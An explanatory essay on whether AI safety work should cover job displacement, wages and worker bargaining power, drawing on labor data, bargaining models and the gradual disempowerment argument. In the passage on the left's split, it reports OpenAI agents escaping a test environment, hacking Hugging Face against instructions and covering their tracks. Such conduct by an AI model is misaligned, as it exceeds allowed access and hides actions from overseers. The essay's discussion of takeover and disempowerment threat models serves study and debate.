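# Should AI safety work cover job loss and worker power?

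## What is in dispute: jobs, worker power and the scope of AI safety

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Much of the field formed around the fear that an advanced system could wipe out humanity or permanently escape human control. People in the field disagree over whether it should also cover job automation, wages and workers' bargaining power. Those who want labor included argue that harm to workers is itself a safety problem, that the loss of work could leave people without control over society, and that taking up labor issues would win the field allies. Their opponents want the field to stay focused on catastrophe, partly because many other people already work on jobs.

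At a US Senate hearing on May 16, 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, mistook a warning about humanity's survival for one about jobs. He was questioning Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) records that Blumenthal read out Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman may have had in mind the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal called "my biggest nightmare in the long term".

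Altman had meant extinction. *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI*, a forum post by a listener, noted that he let the misreading stand and talked about employment instead. He told the senators that GPT-4, OpenAI's model at the time, was good at "tasks, not jobs", and that better jobs would follow the ones it did away with. Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, pointed out that employment was probably not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not yet said what was. Altman then spoke of "significant harm to the world", still without mentioning extinction. Two weeks later, KTVZ reported, he joined hundreds of AI scientists and researchers in a public statement. The statement, as quoted in Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority.

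Twitter users mocked Blumenthal. The AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, recalled the mockery two years later and thought it reasonable. (Whittlestone dates the hearing to July 2023, but the transcript and CNN (2023) both put it in May.) But Whittlestone then asks whether the two threats are as different as they sound. If AI replaced almost all human work, people might end up with too little power to secure the resources they live on, a path that researchers call gradual disempowerment. Blumenthal was wrong about what Altman meant, but that does not settle whether job loss belongs among the gravest risks.

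### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing control of its future. Blumenthal's nightmare was labor displacement, in which machines take over tasks that people did for pay, whether or not those people find other work. Altman expected displaced workers to find better jobs, as after earlier waves of technology. Marcus told the same hearing that past experience did not guarantee this, and that general AI would in time replace a large fraction of human jobs.

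Two more terms, labor share and worker power, concern people who are still working. The labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers as pay rather than to owners of capital. If a country earns $100 and its workers take home $60, the labor share is 60 percent. It can fall without layoffs. Worker power is the ability of workers, alone or organized, to influence pay, conditions and the use of technology. It rests on their ability to withhold work.

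AI ethics is research and criticism that centers on harms AI does now, such as bias, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Labor falls under ethics rather than safety partly by historical accident. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of their largest models for six months. It drew more than 30,000 signatures and bitter criticism from people who worked on present harms. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the two caricatures that came out of the dispute. "Ethics" people supposedly cared about bias, inequality and the mistreatment of workers and thought the excitement about AI unjustified, while "Alignment" people supposedly cared about extinction and thought the excitement justified. The ethics side believed that funding for existential risk came at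 the expense of work on present harms, and some on the alignment side denied there was any such imbalance. Alignment people compared working only on present harms to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

The paper aimed to counter these stereotypes. It argued that the main real difference between the two sides was how likely they thought an uncontrollable AI was, and it listed other questions on which people in the same camp disagreed, including whether AI would soon do most of the economically useful tasks that humans do. A person can believe that it will and still doubt that AI will kill anyone, which was roughly Blumenthal's position.

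### Why people who keep their jobs can lose too

Employers set pay partly according to what a refusal to work would cost them. A cheaper substitute for workers lowers that cost, and layoff counts don't capture this effect of displacement.

Suppose a worker brings in $40 an hour for a firm and could earn $16 elsewhere. Any wage between those two numbers leaves both sides better off than no deal, and if they split the difference, the wage is $28. If software can then do the same work for $24 an hour, the firm has no reason to pay more than that. The two sides now split the gap between $16 and $24, and the wage drops to $20. The worker still has the job and still brings in $40, but the wage has fallen from 70 to 50 percent of that. A strike used to cost the firm $12 an hour in profit, but now costs it only $4, because it can replace the $20 worker with $24 software. If other firms lay people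 off and competition for the alternative job lowers its pay from $16 to $12, the worker's wage falls again, to $18.

The general formula for the wage is *w* = *b* + *β*(*c* − *b*), where *b* is what the worker could earn elsewhere and *c* is the most the employer would pay before turning to a substitute or leaving the work undone. The worker's bargaining strength, *β*, is a number between 0 and 1 (one half in the example). Displacement lowers *c* for everyone whose tasks the machine can do, and lowers *b* for anyone who competes with displaced workers.

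The result depends on AI being a substitute for the worker. Where a tool makes a worker more productive but cannot do the job alone, *c* rises and pay can rise with it. If the worker produces $50 an hour and has no substitute, the same split gives $33. Altman saw AI this way in 2023, and how long that holds depends on how much of a job AI can take over. *Obsolete*, a 2026 book by the journalist Garrison Lovely, treats replacement as the industry's stated aim. Jacobin's review of the book, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), cites OpenAI's charter, which defines artificial general intelligence as a system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The reviewer also describes a friend, a software engineer, whose colleagues now respond to every hard problem by asking why they shouldn't just give it to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The friend still has the job but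 feels interchangeable. This is a single anecdote, but it is a fair illustration of a falling *c*.

Employers can benefit from threatening to replace workers with AI even if the software does not work. LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* argues that corporations use the prospect of replacement to push workers to work harder for less pay, and that some firms that claimed to have replaced staff later quietly rehired them or brought in gig workers. The Nation (2024) finds a precedent in the 1940s, when car executives coined the word "automation" to help them fight their newly unionized workers. The new machines often changed jobs just enough to take them outside the union contract. Publishers Weekly's *The AI Con* recounts that screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over a studio plan to pay them a lower rate for "rewriting" AI scripts, even when the changes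 amounted to a new script.

LPE Project and The Nation conclude that people should stop believing the story that AI will replace workers. That would help where an employer is bluffing, but it would do little where AI can actually do the work, and a threat that an employer can carry out weakens workers for longer than a bluff does.

### Four meanings of "on the agenda"

People who argue about whether labor belongs on AI safety's agenda are often arguing about different decisions. One is what researchers should study. Whittlestone, for instance, wants research on which kinds of job humans should keep doing so that humanity keeps control of politics and infrastructure, and on measures such as AI's share of national output. Another is what funders should support, since an important topic may already have enough money. Whittlestone suspects that many people who worry about extreme risk regard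 job displacement as outside their field and not especially neglected.

Policy groups also choose what to ask of lawmakers. Space in a bill and lobbyists' meetings are limited, so a request for wage insurance may compete with a request for safety testing. Finally, campaigners choose what to say in public, based on whether listeners will find the message credible and urgent.

A person can consistently answer yes to one of these questions and no to another. An economist may want safety institutes to study the labor share of income but oppose labor clauses in a bill on dangerous models. A campaigner may open every speech with job loss but ask Congress only for limits on the most powerful systems. A foundation may decline to fund labor research because labor economists already do it well, but still hope that its grantees read the results.

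### Who stands where

AI ethics critics make workers one of their main concerns and mostly reject talk of extinction. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power*, for example, accuses technology companies of redesigning work to devalue human labor. Some left-wing writers agree that extinction talk is a distraction. Branko Marcetic's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (Jacobin, 2026) argues that people don't need to wait for a future catastrophe to see the damage. Others on the left accept the danger of extinction. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) calls for fear and aggressive regulation.

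Safety advocates who want a narrow agenda hold that extinction outranks everything else and that labor already has its own experts and institutions. Those who want a broader agenda believe that present harms and possible catastrophes share the same causes. Lovely, who calls this group "reformers", identifies those causes as competitive pressure, concentrated power and a lack of accountability. A position paper by Hazra and co-authors goes further and treats harm to workers as a safety problem in its own right.

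The split on the left is recent and has shifted within a year. In February 2026, Kagan-Kans accused the left as a movement, in *The left is missing out on AI*, of refusing to engage seriously with the technology. By September, left-wing magazines were carrying arguments on both sides. Leigh Phillips describes the events that prompted them in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment, reached the internet and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, covering their tracks. A researcher had resigned from Anthropic in alarm, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI.

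Phillips's opponents call the alarm "criti-hype", a term that Lee Vinsel, a scholar of science and technology, coined in 2021 for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the people who sell it. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make the best-known case for applying the term to AI in *The AI Con* (2025). The book opens at a Senate forum in late 2023, where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked everyone present for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity. Answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna argue that such numbers rest on fantasy and appeal to powerful people because they can picture themselves as humanity's saviors while ignoring harm to actual people. The book's examples of such harm include Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff, two Black residents of Detroit whom police arrested after faulty facial recognition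 matches.

Their cover text dismisses the idea that AI will replace all jobs, but warns that companies use the hype to replace meaningful work with jobs that treat people like machines. Hanna told Hayes (2026), in *AI Is Class Warfare. Workers Are Fighting Back*, that employers use AI as "a cudgel against the working class". The charge of criti-hype therefore also applies to claims about job loss. If a forecast of extinction advertises the product, so does a forecast of mass unemployment. On this view, a safety group that took up job loss by predicting the end of work would also be advertising the product.

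Other critics of the industry find that too dismissive. *What to Fear with AI* (2026), a blogger's response to the book, dismisses worries about sentient machines but points out that the people pushing AI openly intend to put millions out of work. *What's the right way to talk about AI* (2025) takes up the argument that calling the technology useless distracts from its effects on employment, and asks who cares whether AI "thinks" if it is better than you at your job. *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us* adds that the political projects behind AI would remain even if every exaggeration were removed.

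Phillips's own answer draws on the fable of the boy who cried wolf, in which false alarms make people slow to respond to a real wolf. Phillips argues that suspicion about motives cannot replace looking at the evidence. Many of those raising the alarm do not sell AI, and Phillips names Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned of a systemic risk to banks. Bailey's warning does not support a forecast of extinction, but it does count against the idea that the industry invented the worry. Phillips also says that a reader need not find extinction especially plausible to accept that the dangers are greater than the skeptics allow. Phillips wants a "pincer movement" of labor power and state regulation.

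Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026), published a day earlier, accepts that the worried insiders believe what they say but disputes their theory. Seymour argues that a language model, like a thermostat, has no goals of its own and so cannot form new ones such as self-preservation. This is a better argument than the one about motives, but it is not enough to support Seymour's conclusion. The agents that hacked Hugging Face did so against instructions, and a regulator has to deal with that conduct whether or not the agents had goals of their own.

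These disputes may owe more to different forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect than to a clash of values between people who care about workers and people who care about the species. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied the views on AI of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview show. They used language models to break down each guest's views into chains of premises, then paired optimistic chains with pessimistic ones and identified where each pair first diverged. On employment, 48 percent of those points were forecasts, 38 percent were claims about cause and effect, and about 7 percent were values. On existential risk, causes and forecasts together made up about two thirds, and values 11 percent. In 37 percent of the opposed pairs on employment, the two positions could not both be true, compared with 82 percent on existential risk.

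One podcast's guests are a narrow sample, and the study did not examine the dispute over what AI safety should cover, where values may matter more. Values also matter to some extent in the dispute over jobs. Altman and the investor Ray Dalio, whom the study compared, both expected AI to eliminate jobs. They disagreed about whether the gains would spread and whether the disruption would correct itself, which evidence could in principle settle, but also about whether a change that is good on average still calls for urgent action on behalf of the people it harms.

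## The argument that harm to workers is itself a safety problem

Some advocates want AI safety to cover labor because job loss might lead to other harms, such as a loss of human control. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) argue more directly in *Position* that AI safety should prioritize the future of work because harm to workers is one of the harms the field exists to prevent. The paper won an Outstanding Position Paper award in July 2025 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

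Their argument has three premises. The first is that safety research aims to make AI beneficial to people, so damage to livelihoods counts as a safety problem, along with bad outputs and rogue systems. The second is that companies are moving from tools that assist workers to systems that replace them, faster than society can adapt. The third is that the companies that gain from this also lobby over AI rules, so neither markets nor regulators will reliably correct the harm. They conclude that the greatest immediate risk from AI may be "systematic disruption of human agency and economic dignity in the workforce".

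A supporter of a narrow agenda can accept the second and third premises and still reject the first. If every harm from AI is a safety problem, the field has no boundary. The paper shows how broad the field could become, since only three of its six risks are mainly about jobs and pay.

| Risk in the paper | Main subject |
|---|---|
| Competing firms rush out systems and leave the costs for later, including insecure jobs | Jobs and household income |
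| Automation outpaces workers' ability to adapt and favors the highly skilled | Jobs and skills |
| A few firms take the gains while workers lose bargaining power | Pay and worker power |
| Poorer countries come to depend on AI built elsewhere | Global inequality |
| Students and researchers who lean on AI learn less, and AI text is hard to detect | Learning |
| Firms train models on creative work without permission or fair payment | Copyright and creative workers' income |

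The paper explains the first risk through household saving. People with fairly predictable careers can borrow when they earn little and save when they earn more, which keeps their standard of living steady. If AI makes future pay hard to predict, workers in threatened occupations have to save more of what they earn now. The paper's main evidence of displacement comes from online freelancing, where posts for writing and coding jobs fell by 21 percent after ChatGPT appeared, and posts for image creation fell by 17 percent after image generators did. Freelance work is an early place to look for displacement because clients can stop buying it without dismissing anyone.

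The six recommendations are just as mixed. One is for governments to provide better unemployment insurance, wider safety nets and retraining. A second is to promote workers' interests by weakening the largest companies, and to have researchers publish their data and model weights. A third is for workers and AI developers to lobby together so that large firms don't write the rules. Two more concern labels and watermarks for AI-generated content, and the last is to make companies disclose their training data and pay royalties to the people who created it.

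Only the first of these deals directly with someone who has lost a job. It also tells AI researchers to build safeguards into systems that automate work, but doesn't describe what a safeguard against replacing workers would be. Publishing model weights might even speed up displacement by making it cheaper for every employer to replace workers.

### Is the technology the cause?

The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank that focuses on workers, accepts that American workers have done badly but blames policy choices rather than technology. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, Bivens and Zipperer (2024) trace slow wage growth since 1979 to the decline of unions, a minimum wage that Congress let erode, and long periods of avoidable unemployment. They call technology an alibi for these choices.

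Bivens and Zipperer give the example of the "black box" that records what a long-haul truck is doing. Trucking companies first installed it to check that drivers took their required rest. Employers now also use it to make sure they pay only for time spent moving cargo. Drivers could use the same records to prove that they waited nine hours in line at a port and should be paid for that time. Bivens and Zipperer argue that employers' power decides which use prevails, and that a strong truckers' union in the 1950s would have kept the box out.

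If they are right, the remedy has little to do with AI. They want easier union organizing, more generous social insurance and low unemployment. They expect AI-specific labor laws to achieve little, though they think terms on AI make sense in contracts at individual workplaces. This complicates the case for safety groups taking up labor. The harm would be real, but the people best placed to reduce it would be those who already work on union law and interest rates.

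The bargaining example in the previous section shows the limits of that remedy. The worker could earn $16 an hour elsewhere, the software cost $24, and the wage settled at $20. A union that won the worker three quarters of the gap would raise the wage to $22. A tighter labor market that lifted the outside option to $20 would do the same without a union. Together they would raise it to $23. But nothing on the list can raise the wage above $24, and it was $28 before the software arrived. Getting back to $28 would require changing the employer's option of buying the software, for instance through a contract that limits its use. Power and technology therefore both matter, and the cheaper the substitute becomes, the less a union can win by bargaining over pay alone.

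### When more output saves jobs

Whether a firm needs fewer people also depends on how much more it sells. Suppose a firm makes 100 units with 100 workers. AI then does 40 percent of the work, so each unit needs 0.6 of a worker. If sales don't change, 60 jobs remain. To keep all 100, the firm has to sell 100 ÷ 0.6, or about 167 units, a rise of 67 percent. If sales rise by 25 percent, the firm needs 125 × 0.6 = 75 workers and cuts 25 jobs.

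Suppose, for simplicity, that labor is the firm's only cost, the AI is free, and the firm passes the whole saving on to its customers. The price then falls by 40 percent. Customers who buy 25 percent more at that price spend 75 percent of what they used to, and they can spend the other 25 percent on something else, which can pay for jobs in other firms.

Bivens and Zipperer rely on this effect. They cite estimates by the economists David Autor and Anna Salomons that a 1 percent rise in productivity in one industry cuts employment there by about 0.1 percent, but that cheaper goods and extra spending add more jobs elsewhere than the industry loses. They also point out that fast productivity growth in the US has tended to coincide with low unemployment. Occupations' shares of total employment changed about half as fast after 2000 as between 1940 and 1980, despite the internet.

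This is the best reason to expect new work to replace old. Hazra and colleagues list the objection among the views opposed to theirs but don't answer it there. They would have to answer it with their point about speed. Bivens and Zipperer concede part of that point, acknowledging that some displaced workers, especially older ones, never find a job as good as the one they lost. The new jobs also depend on the savings reaching people who spend them, and on the new work being something AI can't do as cheaply. Bivens and Zipperer assumed that AI would add at most about one percentage point a year to productivity growth, the most optimistic projection they knew of in March 2024, but allowed that AI might be the exception. Their historical evidence is a weak guide to a technology that could take over the old jobs and the new ones at once.

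### What the 2026 data show

The most closely watched evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how much of the work language models could do, then compares the most exposed two fifths with the rest.

Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Their employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the less exposed ones (0.89 /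 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap.

Most of the gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people, and less of it comes from dismissals. The gap is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks. Base pay has hardly changed.

The study's headline figure rose from 13 percent to 16 and then 19 over successive versions, but this exaggerates the trend because the method changed. The first two figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for what was happening at each firm, while the latest comes from a simpler comparison. By that measure, the gap was already 15 percent in July 2025, so it has widened by about four points in a year.

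The cause is still in dispute. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates and that others pointed to overhiring in tech or to remote work. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the new version, replies that the gap remains when tech firms and computer occupations are left out, and that it kept growing long after interest rates peaked. It also lists points against its case: the gap shrinks after accounting for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP data. It does not claim to have shown that AI is the cause.

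Findings from Europe fit the same pattern. In *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post from October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report that permanent hires of young people in France have fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022. They found no difference in total employment between firms that use AI heavily and other firms. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes similar drops in the hiring of exposed young workers in Britain.

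Other researchers have found little damage. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the US government's monthly household survey to check whether unemployment among new graduates jumped in the summer of 2026. It found no jump compared with earlier summers, or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. The graduates' rate was nearly two points higher when it included people who wanted a job but had stopped looking, but that broader rate didn't rise significantly either. These results are compatible with the payroll data, because a graduate who can't get hired as a programmer and takes a job in a less exposed field still counts as employed.

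The evidence on wages is less settled. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, measuring exposure to AI by people's actual use of Anthropic's Claude. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7 percent lower in heavily exposed occupations than in the others, but they detected no effect on employment. The loss was 10.7 percent in the bottom quarter of the wage scale, with no significant loss at the top.

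This is nearly the reverse of the payroll study, in which employment changed but pay did not. It fits the bargaining mechanism better, since workers keep their jobs but lose pay. But the pattern among low-wage workers may have another explanation. They won unusually large raises in the tight labor market of 2021 to 2023, and when those raises ended, their wage growth would have slowed the most, with or without AI. Edlich and Slok work for Apollo, an investment firm. Their single study is a reason to track pay as well as jobs, but it doesn't establish that AI is cutting wages.

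### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Announced layoffs are weaker evidence than this research, though they get more press coverage. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that US employers announce and records the reasons they give. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the firm's figures, says that employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI from January to November 2026, which is 160 percent more than in the same months of 2025 and 21 percent of all announced cuts.

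The share looks large partly because other cuts fell. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, gives a total of 692,510 cuts for the period, down 41 percent from a year earlier, with government cuts down 92 percent. The AI-attributed cuts would be about 12 percent of the 2025 total. They are also small compared with ordinary turnover. Bivens and Zipperer note that in the year before the pandemic, 3.7 percent of American workers, or more than five million people, left their jobs each month.

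The number of job cuts that employers blame on AI changes much more from month to month than the technology does. It was about 1,300 in October and 20,992 in November. Some of the announcements cover several years, such as Procter & Gamble's plan to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030.

A firm that cuts jobs because it hired too many people or lost customers has a reason to blame AI, since that makes the cuts look like progress. *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* (Tangermann, 2026) reports on a survey in which more than 90 percent of executives said AI had not affected employment, and almost as many said it had not affected productivity. Challenger and the labor-data company Lightcast offer a sensible test: a layoff plan that cites AI should name the work that AI changes (Human Resources Director, *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026).

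The count can also be too low, because employers don't announce jobs they decide not to advertise. Surveys about lost jobs have the same gap, since a 23-year-old whom nobody hired has no lost job to report. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov poll of 1,250 American workers in which about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, 6 percent said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, and 9 percent credited AI with a promotion. If the payroll study is right that most of the change is in hiring, layoff counts and these surveys both miss most of it.

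### Does this belong to AI safety?

So far the data support concern about young workers in particular occupations but do not show a general collapse in employment. Many people in AI safety would accept that and still say that others should handle the problem.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a reference work for the field chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by more than 30 countries, has a section on labor market impacts. It classes them as a systemic risk, alongside risks to human autonomy and apart from malicious use and malfunctions. This conflicts with one version of the objection, which holds that job loss is a matter for governance, while safety is about systems that fail or that people misuse.

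Labor can appear in a safety report, but job loss still differs from other safety problems. When a model replaces a bookkeeper, it may be doing exactly what its developer and user wanted. Research that makes models more reliable and obedient won't help the bookkeeper, and may make the model a better replacement. Misuse is partly similar, because a model that helps someone build a weapon is also doing what its user asked, and everyone counts that as a safety problem. But almost everyone agrees that the model should refuse to help with the weapon. Automating bookkeeping is legal and lowers costs for customers, and how much the bookkeeper should get in return is a political question that a developer can't answer by setting a threshold in a safety test. This is an argument against treating job loss as a technical safety problem, but not against studying it or making policy on it.

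The next objection is that economists, unions and politicians already work on labor, so an extra researcher or dollar may do more good on a danger that few people study. As the evidence above shows, a university and a payroll company update their figures every month, a central bank publishes on the subject, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite more than a dozen recent studies of the same question. A safety institute that ran one more study of graduate unemployment would add very little.

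Yet most of this work describes what has already happened. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they make no predictions, and Bivens and Zipperer reasoned from a modest forecast of what AI would do. Far fewer people ask what happens to pay and bargaining power if AI becomes able to do most jobs, the case that people in AI safety worry about. The neglected part of the subject is therefore narrow and close to what the AI safety field already does.

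Safety researchers mostly don't know how to design unemployment insurance, and the paper by Hazra and colleagues makes only general requests about it. Bivens and Zipperer say that AI's effects on national security and disinformation are outside their field. But economists need to know which tasks AI can do and how people use it, and AI companies and those who test their models have that information. Both the payroll study and Edlich and Slok's wage study rely on Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. Safety researchers can supply such data, and forecasts of what models will soon be able to do, without becoming labor economists.

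### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics in AI ethics argue that talk of extinction distracts from harms such as those to workers, rather than the other way around. If they were right, people who warn of catastrophe would be making things worse for workers even if they never mentioned jobs.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, April 2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, while others read headlines about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits. The researchers then measured how concerned people were about each kind of risk.

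The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without reducing their worry about immediate harms, including bias and job loss. In every condition, people remained much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones.

This is good evidence against the simplest form of the critics' claim, that readers who hear about extinction stop caring about discrimination or jobs. But the experiments tested only one brief exposure to headlines, while the critics are complaining about years of coverage. The experiments also didn't test whether talk about jobs lowers concern about catastrophe, which is the other side's worry. The result may not hold in reverse, because people's levels of concern about the two issues are so different to begin with.

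The experiments also don't show whether different concerns compete for money or legislation. A survey respondent can be very worried about everything at once, but grant budgets and committee time are limited. The ethics side's complaint in 2023 was about funding, and a survey of the public can't show whether it was right.

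## How the loss of work could cost people control over society

If firms and governments no longer need people's work, they may have less reason to care what people want. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future this way, even without any AI system plotting against it. This could happen just because firms, officials and consumers keep choosing whatever is cheaper or works better.

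### From cheap labor to lost influence

Economies and governments mostly deliver things people want, though nothing guarantees that they will. Kulveit and colleagues think they do so for two reasons. People deliberately steer institutions when they vote, strike or boycott. Institutions also need people, and so have to keep them fed, educated and reasonably cooperative. In the United States, pay for work makes up about 60 percent of national income and consumer spending about 70 percent, so the economy consists largely of people making things for other people.

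States similarly depend on people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its police. Rulers who needed skilled workers and a willing army had a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

AI could weaken this dependence because it might substitute for human thinking in general. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person still has to know which sum to do, and AI could do both. Firms that insisted on human oversight would then lose business to firms that didn't, and governments would fear falling behind their rivals. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers but not for software. Once people expect AI to take over an occupation, fewer train for it, which speeds up the shift to AI.

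As institutions come to need people less, ordinary citizens lose influence. A government funded by taxes on AI profits loses little revenue if its citizens are badly educated or angry. It could use automated surveillance to stop protests before they grow, and replacing police officers with machines would remove the chance of officers siding with the crowd. AI would also produce much of what people read and watch, and so influence what they want and whether they object.

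Losses of control in one area make losses in another more likely. For example, AI companies can spend their profits on lobbying against limits on what they do, which raises their profits further. Attempts to make up for a loss can also backfire. If the state replaces lost wages with benefits, people become dependent on it at a time when it needs them less.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than today but control a shrinking part of the economy. In "absolute disempowerment", AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs.

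In this argument, people lose jobs once AI becomes cheaper than human workers, but several other things have to happen before they lose control over society. AI has to replace most work, and firms and governments have to hand over decisions as well as tasks. Voters and owners have to fail to use the control they still have, and countries have to fail to agree on limits that each is reluctant to adopt alone. The recent fall in hiring of young workers is weak evidence for any of this. Wages may not be a useful warning sign either. The paper describes a scenario, based on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise for years and then collapse shortly before automation is complete.

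### How people can gain income and lose power

Suppose an economy produces 100 units and workers receive 60 of them. AI then triples output, but workers' share of it falls to 10 percent. The government taxes the owners of capital and gives workers 60 units.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 300 |
| Labor share | 60% | 10% |
| Labor income | 60 | 30 |
| Transfers to workers | 0 | 60 |
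| Workers' total income | 60 | 90 |
| Owners' income after tax | 40 | 210 |
| Output lost if workers cut their hours by 1% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

Workers are 50 percent better off, but threatening to stop work gives them only one-sixth as much leverage as before. The last row assumes that pay reflects marginal product, the output added by one more hour of work. If the wage *w* equals ∂*Y*/∂*L*, the labor share *wL*/*Y* equals (∂*Y*/∂*L*)(*L*/*Y*), the percentage by which output changes when hours change by 1 percent. If that percentage stayed the same for larger stoppages, workers who halved their hours would cut output by 34 percent before the change and by 7 percent after it.

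The assumption can understate workers' leverage. In the earlier bargaining example, the worker brought in $40 an hour and earned $28, so the employer stood to lose more than the wage. The calculation also spreads the stoppage evenly over all workers, but a few people who run a power grid can stop far more output than their pay suggests.

The transfers also give the government power over workers, because two thirds of their income now depends on its decisions. Citizens depend on the government in a similar way in rentier states, which are funded by oil or other outside income instead of taxes on their citizens. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as warnings, and says that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil pays for public jobs and subsidies. But citizens there can't vote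 their rulers out, so the two countries are still examples of people having income without political power.

Workers can also lose power before they lose income. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of the politics of AI and work in 33 parliaments, gives the example of a worker whose employer compares the price of the worker's output with the price of an automated alternative. That worker has already lost economic power, but the loss won't appear in unemployment claims.

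Whittlestone, building on work by Kulveit and colleagues, thinks job displacement may be an extreme risk if AI does most cognitive tasks better than people, firms automate a large majority of valuable work, and people don't keep high-level control over the AI systems that do it. Whittlestone calls these assumptions debatable but not unreasonable.

### Would people keep control anyway?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson accepts that wages could disappear but doubts that humanity as a whole would lose economic control. If AI does all the work and can't own anything, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition from cheap copies could push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. Aligned AI, meaning AI that does what its owners want, would invest their money and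 warn them if they were about to lose control. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either a few people gaining extreme power or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe.

*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) uses a simple model that defines human economic power as the fraction of all labor income that goes to humans. In the model, this fraction collapses as AI labor grows. But the definition leaves out income from property, so a billionaire who lived on shares in AI companies would count as powerless. The model therefore doesn't show whether people could keep power by owning capital.

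But ownership protects only people who own something. Suppose in the example above that one person in ten owns all the capital and the other nine do all the work. The average owner's income goes from 6 times the average worker's to 21 times, even after the transfers. Davidson agrees that the argument points to an extreme concentration of power, and that this could happen without anyone plotting to seize it. Humans would still control society, but most people would have lost their share of that control.

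The owners' position may not be secure either. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that people who own a vast machine economy but neither produce anything nor make its decisions may not have their property rights respected. He compares them to kings who became figureheads, but says this outcome is far from certain. The comparison supports Davidson in one respect, because Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France lost their power in violent revolutions, which look more like a takeover than a gradual decline.

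Aligning AI with its owners also doesn't resolve conflicts between owners and everyone else. An AI that is perfectly aligned with a company can lobby against a tax that most people want. Kulveit and colleagues stress that society can gradually stop serving human interests even while each AI system does what it was told.

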